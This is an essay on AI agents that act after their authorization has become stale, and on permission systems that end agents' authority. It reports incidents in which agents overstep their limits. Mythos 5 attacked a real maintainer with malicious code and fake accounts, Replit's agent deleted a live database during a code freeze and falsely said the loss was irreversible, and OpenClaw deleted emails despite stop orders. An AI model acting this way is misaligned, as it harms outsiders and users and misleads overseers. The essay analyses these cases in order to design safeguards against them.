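AISI had its own incident in July 2026, after authorizing several models to solve a cybersecurity challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Cyber Daily, the institute had not thought it necessary to tell models with alignment training to leave outsiders alone, and a configuration error had left the challenge without an apparent solution. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Incident Report* states that security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. Staff were able to intervene quickly once they knew, but they had lacked an earlier warning. The institute has since tightened its monitoring and stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests.

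Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tested whether a correct premise would have prevented the attack. They cut off the record just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, summarized it, and edited the summary to say in various ways that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue in a simulation. With about four corrections, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with sixteen, it continued the attack in every simulated sample. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

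Safeguards that only tell the agent what has changed may therefore fail. An agent told on Saturday that a folder now holds customer records might answer correctly about the folder and still delete it, whereas an order not to delete it would probably work. Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern when it ignored a fact about the company but responded to a prohibition.

The result seems to conflict with Anthropic's, in which one plain statement kept Mythos 5 from taking its original route. Timing may explain the difference, since Anthropic's statement came as the model was choosing a plan, while AISI's corrections were in a long summary of nearly complete work. Neither replay can settle how the model would behave outside a test, because a model that identifies a replay as a simulation is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment for that reason. Both replays also began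 in the middle of a harmful run, so they show how hard it is to turn a model back but are weaker evidence of whether a correct premise on the first day would have kept it from starting.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. SFist (2025) reports that he had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them and had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

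Lemkin was relying on a written order to restrain the agent, though he already had reason to doubt that it would work. In a post the day after the deletion, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he described getting up early to return to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". By his account, he and the agent rewrote much of the app that day before it deleted the database. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* instead describes him ordering the freeze and returning later to find the data gone. His post makes a long absence unlikely, but he could have prevented the deletion only if the agent had shown it to him first, as he had asked.

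The agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked". That is poor evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted. It also told him that nobody could reverse the deletion. Dhaka Stream reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the company had backups and a one-click restore. Lemkin recovered the data. The public accounts don't establish whether the agent still had the freeze instruction in its context when it acted.

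Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separate databases protect live data even if an agent forgets or ignores the freeze.

### OpenClaw and the inbox

OpenClaw is an agent program that people run on their own computers and direct through chat messages. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, used it on her main inbox. She told it to suggest emails to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). Çıtak (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

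Yue had trusted the arrangement because it worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that this caused the agent to lose her instruction. She noticed within minutes. Her screenshots show that she sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., the last an order in capitals to stop, while the agent kept issuing commands to delete more emails. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

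Her explanation is plausible, since compaction had the same effect on some agents in the simulated inbox experiment, but it is still a guess. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) accordingly attributes it to Yue. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later reply in which she said she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find and might have missed something.

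Afterwards the agent edited a memory file that survives compaction, according to 3DTested. That could preserve an instruction to ask first, but it doesn't make stop messages more reliable. To stop the agent reliably from her phone, Yue would have needed a control that ended the program directly, without depending on the model to read and obey a message.

### Whether less lead time would have helped

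| Case | Main source of failure | Would a shorter lead time have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests | The testers' premise was false from the start | No. They would have approved another hour on the same premise. |
| Anthropic's research model | The same false premise, then a target that disappeared | Probably, if the run had ended when the target did. |
| Early Opus 4.6 | The same false premise, then a target the agent had disabled | No, but a working command to end the run probably would have. |
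| AISI's test | The testers misjudged what the models would do without explicit limits | No. |
| Replit | The agent lost or disregarded a limit | No. Lemkin had worked with it that same day. |
| OpenClaw | The agent reportedly lost a limit | Not in hours, but perhaps in steps. |

Most of these authorizations were mistaken from the start or failed because of what the agent did with them. The rules behind the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and the prompts in Anthropic's tests would have been just as wrong a minute after someone approved them.

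Shorter runs could still have limited the damage. Opus 4.7 would not have found the real company if its run had ended after 1,000 actions, and Mythos 5 published its software about three-quarters of the way through its run. But a shorter run only gives the agent less time to do harm, and the testers might have started another. A checkpoint would have helped if someone had read the record and noticed the outside systems. Yue could have given OpenClaw the inbox in batches small enough to avoid compaction, which would have shortened the lead time in steps even if the whole job took as long.

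Only the case of the research model's vanished target clearly involves a premise that expired with time, and that expiry was scheduled. None of the cases resembles the example of the colleague who moves customer records on Saturday, but such cases aren't necessarily rare. An agent that deletes the specified folder when it is no longer appropriate to do so has still followed its instructions, so the company may well record a staff mistake and never report an AI incident.

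### Rates and uneventful runs

Incident reports cannot supply a failure rate, even when they include the total number of runs. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, even if it never came near a real system. AISI found ten among 122, or about one in twelve, but those 122 runs all came from a single challenge with internet access enabled and no apparent solution. Neither figure measures how often an agent does harm when a premise fails in ordinary office work.

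Nobody has counted the code freezes that Replit's agent respected or the inboxes that OpenClaw tidied as its users wished. Yue's test inbox is known only because OpenClaw's work on the next inbox went wrong. The two deletions became famous partly because both victims had large audiences.

Accounts of these incidents can be unreliable even on basic facts. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry partly written by AI, says the data was permanently lost, but Lemkin recovered it. In July, Anthropic reported that the research model had stopped on its own after recognizing a real company, and took this as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment for its September assessment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

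## Permission systems that make an agent's authority expire

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model's target shut down on schedule, but the model kept working and broke into an unrelated company's system. Software could have ended the model's access as soon as the target shut down. Ordinary permissions end at a set time or when somebody cancels them, but in 2026 researchers proposed various other triggers for ending them.

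### What a permission records

People usually rely on a standard called OAuth to let one program use another on their behalf. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes an OAuth token as a record of the person's consent, a scope (what the program may do) and a duration. The program sends the token with each request, and the service holding the data decides whether to accept it. The token's contents stay the same after it is issued, even if circumstances change.

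*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) writes a permission as

(resource, operation, constraints, lifetime)

For the weekend clean-up, the resource is the forty marked folders, the operation is deletion, and the lifetime is the 60 hours until six on Monday morning. One constraint is that a folder must not have changed since Friday. An agent that passes part of the job to another agent may shorten the lifetime but never extend it. IETF's *Agent Authorization Envelope* (2026), an Internet-Draft and not an adopted standard, proposes a similar record with blocks for the mandate, the constraints and the period of validity.

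The constraints are hard to encode. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary scope such as "files.read" doesn't include the task's purpose, the documents it concerns, or the requirement that the permission end with the task. A typical token for the clean-up would therefore record only that the agent may delete files in the shared storage until Monday.

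### Authorization decay

Surapani and colleagues use "authorization decay" to describe valid authority becoming stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work goes on. The term covers more than lapsed authorization, since access can become excessive simply because the agent has finished the work. An expiry time deals with only part of the problem, and it can come too late or too early.

Suppose the agent's token lasts until 6 a.m. on Monday, but the agent finishes its task at 8 p.m. on Saturday, when it deletes the last folder. The storage system will accept the token for another 34 hours. If the agent then reads a colleague's note asking somebody to clear out an old project, it can delete that project too, although the administrator never agreed to this.

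A more cautious administrator might issue a token for 24 hours. It expires at six on Saturday evening, while the agent is copying a folder to an archive before deleting the original. The storage system rejects the agent's next request, leaving half the files in both places. The administrator then receives a request to renew "delete access" that doesn't explain what the agent was doing or why. They may refuse and leave the job half done, or grant a whole month to avoid another request. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many renewals encourage this kind of broad, remembered approval.

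*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, found that only 72 dealt with authority. Those 72 offered ways to grant and check permissions, but almost no ways to revoke them as circumstances change or let them expire. Several of the designs below appeared after the survey.

### Five ways to end a permission

Each row of the table applies one design to the clean-up. The interruptions are the times the agent needs a person during the 60 hours.

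| The permission | Catches | Misses | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expires every 12 hours unless renewed | Any change the administrator notices before renewing | Changes after the last renewal, or that a hurried renewal overlooks | 4 |
| Ends after forty deletions | A forty-first deletion | Saturday's move, because that folder is one of the forty | None, unless failed attempts use up the limit |
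| Ends with the task | Use of the login for anything afterwards | Every change during the task | None |
| Needs a fresh check before each deletion | Changes in whatever the check compares, such as the folder's contents | A program that has begun to read an unchanged file | About 0.6 on average |
| Ends when a named premise changes | Listed changes, such as new files or failed backups, once news of them arrives | Changes nobody listed or reported | One per listed change, including harmless ones |

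The 0.6 figure holds if the agent works through the list at a steady pace and colleagues change each folder once every 2,000 hours, as in the earlier example. Approving every deletion separately would require forty interruptions.

The agent's authority expires after 12 hours, at six on Saturday evening. This checkpoint helps only if the administrator opens the folder instead of renewing the authority out of habit.

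Parakhin proved that a limit on uses holds however fast an agent works, but only for each credential separately, not for a group of agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two purchasing agents. Each is allowed to buy one, so together they can buy two. To prevent this, the agents need a shared count, and the system has to check the remaining quantity and reserve an item in one indivisible step. If the system can't tell whether a purchase went through, it should treat the item as possibly bought.

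*Lingering Authority* (2026) shows how a permission can end with part of a task. In the paper, a coding agent has to pass a timeout setting from one file to another. It starts with access to the first file and a test. It gets no further access when it requests unrelated packaging notes. When it needs the second file, a control program called PORTICO grants access, then withdraws it once that part of the work is finished. The clean-up agent could similarly receive access to one folder at a time. That would keep it out of the other folders, but it would still delete the customer records when it reached the folder containing them.

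Rechecking an approval just before an action can still miss changes to the file the action affects. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) reports a live test with language models in which one session read a protected file and queued a change for approval. A second session then obtained its own approval and saved a newer version. When the system released the first change, it rechecked the actor, the target file, the type of operation and the version of the permission. Nobody had revoked the first approval, and all four details were still correct, so the system overwrote the newer version. This was a single run, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

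The system should therefore check that the file is still the version the person approved, and perform the check and the change as one indivisible operation. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a single-use pass for one exact action, with a new approval required if the file or destination changes. On Friday the administrator could approve forty such passes, each tied to a fingerprint of one folder's contents. The folder with the customer records would no longer match its pass. This works for a list, but not for an instruction to cut the storage bill by a third, because on Friday nobody knows exactly which actions that will involve.

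Cancelling a permission when a premise changes can give people more time to respond than checking at the last moment. It could alert somebody at eleven on Saturday morning, when people are awake to decide what to do, rather than 16 hours later, when the agent reaches the folder. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane and Yerramsetti, 2026) combines the two methods. Its system ties each approval to the facts behind it, cancels the approval when a log records a relevant change, and checks again just before the agent acts.

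### Rejecting permissions from an earlier state

Cancelling a permission doesn't by itself stop an action the agent has already queued. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, addresses this by giving an agent's authority a number, called an epoch, that goes up whenever the authority changes. In Shajari's example, a trading agent queues an order under epoch 41. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. The software that submits orders rejects the queued order because it carries the old number, and the order needs a complete new authorization before it can go ahead.

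In the clean-up, a backup failure could reduce the agent's authority from deleting files permanently to moving them into a recoverable bin. Every permanent deletion still in the queue would then have the wrong epoch. The move of customer records affects one folder but doesn't necessarily change what the agent may do in general. For that case, the administrator would need the optional second version number in Shajari's design, which is for facts that matter only to a particular action.

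A premise may also concern the agent. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a "transition envelope" that lists the changes to the agent or its task after which an old permission may remain valid. If the company installed a new model on Saturday and the envelope didn't list that change, the system would suspend the permission, even if the next action were small.

These designs depend on cancellation reaching everything the agent has started. As *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains, an agent may have used one token to create another or to start a job that no longer checks the original token. Cancelling the original at noon on Saturday might therefore not stop a deletion that the storage system had already scheduled for Sunday. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) adds that systems may keep copies of old permissions and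 that requests already under way will finish.

### Standing authority and delegation envelopes

A standing rule, such as emptying the marked folders every Sunday, needs authority that lasts for months. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, separate this long-term authority from the authority to act. In their design, AgentBound, the owner signs a standing delegation that sets the agent's identity, maximum scope, schedule and final expiry date. The delegation alone doesn't let the agent delete anything. Before each run, the system uses the delegation to issue a short-lived permission under the current version of the owner's rules.

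If the company decides on Wednesday to keep all files during an audit and the owner adds this to the rules, the agent running on Sunday has to comply without anyone reauthorizing it. But the weekly update only picks up changes to the rules, so it doesn't account for new facts that leave the rules unchanged, such as customer records that arrive on Saturday. And if the owner leaves the company, the system will keep issuing new permissions based on an old decision until the final expiry date or until somebody revokes it.

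*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes delegation envelopes, sets of actions that a person approves by rule. An action is inside the envelope if it meets conditions on what the person asked for, the evidence the agent may rely on, the method, and who has authority. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and outside it either refers the matter to someone else or does nothing.

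Their example is an agent that rebooks a business trip. It may hold a seat on a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200 and its flight data are less than 15 minutes old. It must ask about a fare near the limit, and it may not buy a ticket or change an international trip without approval. The 15-minute rule limits the age of the evidence, not the length of the permission. Similarly, the administrator could let the clean-up agent work all weekend but require it to compare each folder with Friday's list no more than a minute before acting on it.

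An agent often can't be certain that an action meets the conditions, so Armesto and Kolb also define a version based on probability. The agent may act alone if

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R)

where R is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. If each condition has a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is about 81%. That might be enough for moving a folder to a recoverable bin, but not for deleting it permanently.

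Approving each action separately isn't always enough, because two permitted actions can be harmful together. Suppose two folders hold the only two copies of a contract. Deleting either folder is safe while the other exists, so both deletions pass if they are checked in advance. But once the agent deletes one folder, deleting the other would destroy the last copy. Armesto and Kolb also require the whole sequence of actions to meet a condition, which could prevent this.

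### Which designs have evidence behind them

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides the best evidence that approvals in real products can remain in force after the facts they depended on have changed. The paper identifies 17 security flaws, since fixed by developers, across three deployed agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval still applied after the relevant facts had changed. No publicized incident from 2025 or 2026 clearly matches Saturday's move, but these five flaws show that the same kind of failure occurs. They don't show how often.

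Santos-Grueiro also tested five models on tasks where an approval might stop being valid before the agent acted. The prompt stated the authorization rule. Timely notice of the change prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without notice, all five models usually went ahead, even when they could have found the change by reading the current state. Services that checked the approval at the time of the action refused the unauthorized requests, whether or not the agent had noticed the change.

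Notice helped Santos-Grueiro's models more than it did in the AI Security Institute's replay of Mythos 5, where corrected facts didn't stop the attack. Santos-Grueiro's models started with an explicit rule linking the facts to what they were allowed to do, and they weren't already in the middle of a harmful run. An administrator would be wise to supply both the fact and the rule, and to have the storage system enforce the rule.

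The other tests are narrower. Bhadane and Yerramsetti replayed 42 scripted cases, in which 15 approvals became invalid after being issued. Their system held 14 of the affected actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system was designed never to recheck approvals, so the result shows that their method works on these cases but not that it beats other ways of rechecking. Shajari tested rejection by epoch in scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker. Ibrahim and Li treat each delegation as a condition to check at the time of the request. They support their design with proofs and with speed measurements on artificial data.

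AgentBound has a proposed benchmark but no published results, and Armesto and Kolb describe delegation envelopes as a conceptual framework. None of this work measures how often such a system would interrupt people in a real company, which would determine whether they kept it switched on.

### Buying something while the buyer is away

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), designed for agents to make purchases with proof of what the buyer had authorized. According to PayPal, the first version used an "Intent Mandate" when the buyer was absent. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces this with "open" mandates, which state the buyer's conditions, and "closed" mandates, which cover a particular purchase. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, is continuing to standardize the protocol.

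One of the examples in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The purchase works like this:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy, much like a backbrief.
2. A trusted screen, which runs ordinary code instead of a language model, shows the conditions to the buyer. The buyer approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and leaves.
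3. The signed open mandate names the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use a copy of it.
4. When the agent finds the shoes for $95, it signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase.
5. The shop checks the current basket against the buyer's conditions, and the payment companies check theirs.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* treats a condition as failed if the checking software doesn't recognize it. The shop can then return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the purchase personally, as AP2's *Flow Examples* explains. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of a wider standard for online shopping, requires a shop to refuse any purchase without a mandate if both sides have AP2 switched on.

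AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that will let the agent finish, but it doesn't require one. The sample mandates last one hour. That is long enough to buy something already on sale, but nobody knows when a pair of shoes will drop below $100. The buyer has to estimate how long they will probably want the shoes, and the protocol offers no method for doing so.

Mandates also have use limits. An agent may not present an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. This rule is meant to prevent duplicate purchases. For repeated purchases, the buyer can set a frequency, a maximum number and a total budget, such as one payment a month for up to 12 months. The payment company must then track earlier payments, because the mandate doesn't show how much of the budget is left.

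### Whether the person would still agree

Suppose the buyer buys the same shoes in another shop on Tuesday. On Thursday the price drops to $95, the mandate hasn't expired, and all its conditions hold, so the agent buys a second pair. The main objection to all these designs is that software can check a date or a state of the world, but not whether the person would still agree.

Kaul and colleagues make a similar criticism of ordinary permissions. An agent may be allowed to issue refunds up to a certain amount, but that doesn't settle whether a particular refund needs a manager's approval today. They propose checking the action against further rules from the owner. But those rules are also written in advance, so they can become outdated in the same way.

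One reply is that much of a person's agreement depends on facts that software can check. The administrator agreed because nobody needed the files, and the storage system can show when somebody last opened them. If asked on Friday what would change their mind, the administrator should be able to name several premises that software can check. But people sometimes open files they don't need, and the company may need one that nobody has opened for years. Shajari accepts that a requirement written into the system protects nobody if the system can't observe or enforce it.

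Another reply is to return doubtful cases to the person. AP2 does this with its error, and delegation envelopes do it at the boundary. This only works when the software can detect a doubt, and it would detect none in the case of the second pair of shoes.

A fixed expiry stops the agent unless someone renews its permission, so it doesn't depend on detecting what has changed. If the company's lawyers order everyone to preserve old data on Saturday afternoon, and nobody tells the agent, a permission that ends on Saturday evening will still stop it. The other four designs would not stop it unless somebody had listed such an order as a premise and connected the lawyers' system to the storage. But expiry also stops the agent when nothing is wrong. The administrator could limit these interruptions by letting only the permission for permanent deletion expire, so that the agent could continue surveying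 the folders and moving files into a recoverable bin.

A human representative can't read the absent person's mind either. Agency law holds representatives only to what they should reasonably have concluded from what they knew. A language model can attempt the same judgment, but here too the administrator should let it use that judgment only to decide against acting. The agent may skip a deletion that its permission still allows, but once the permission has expired, it may not go ahead with a deletion on the assumption that the administrator would have renewed it.
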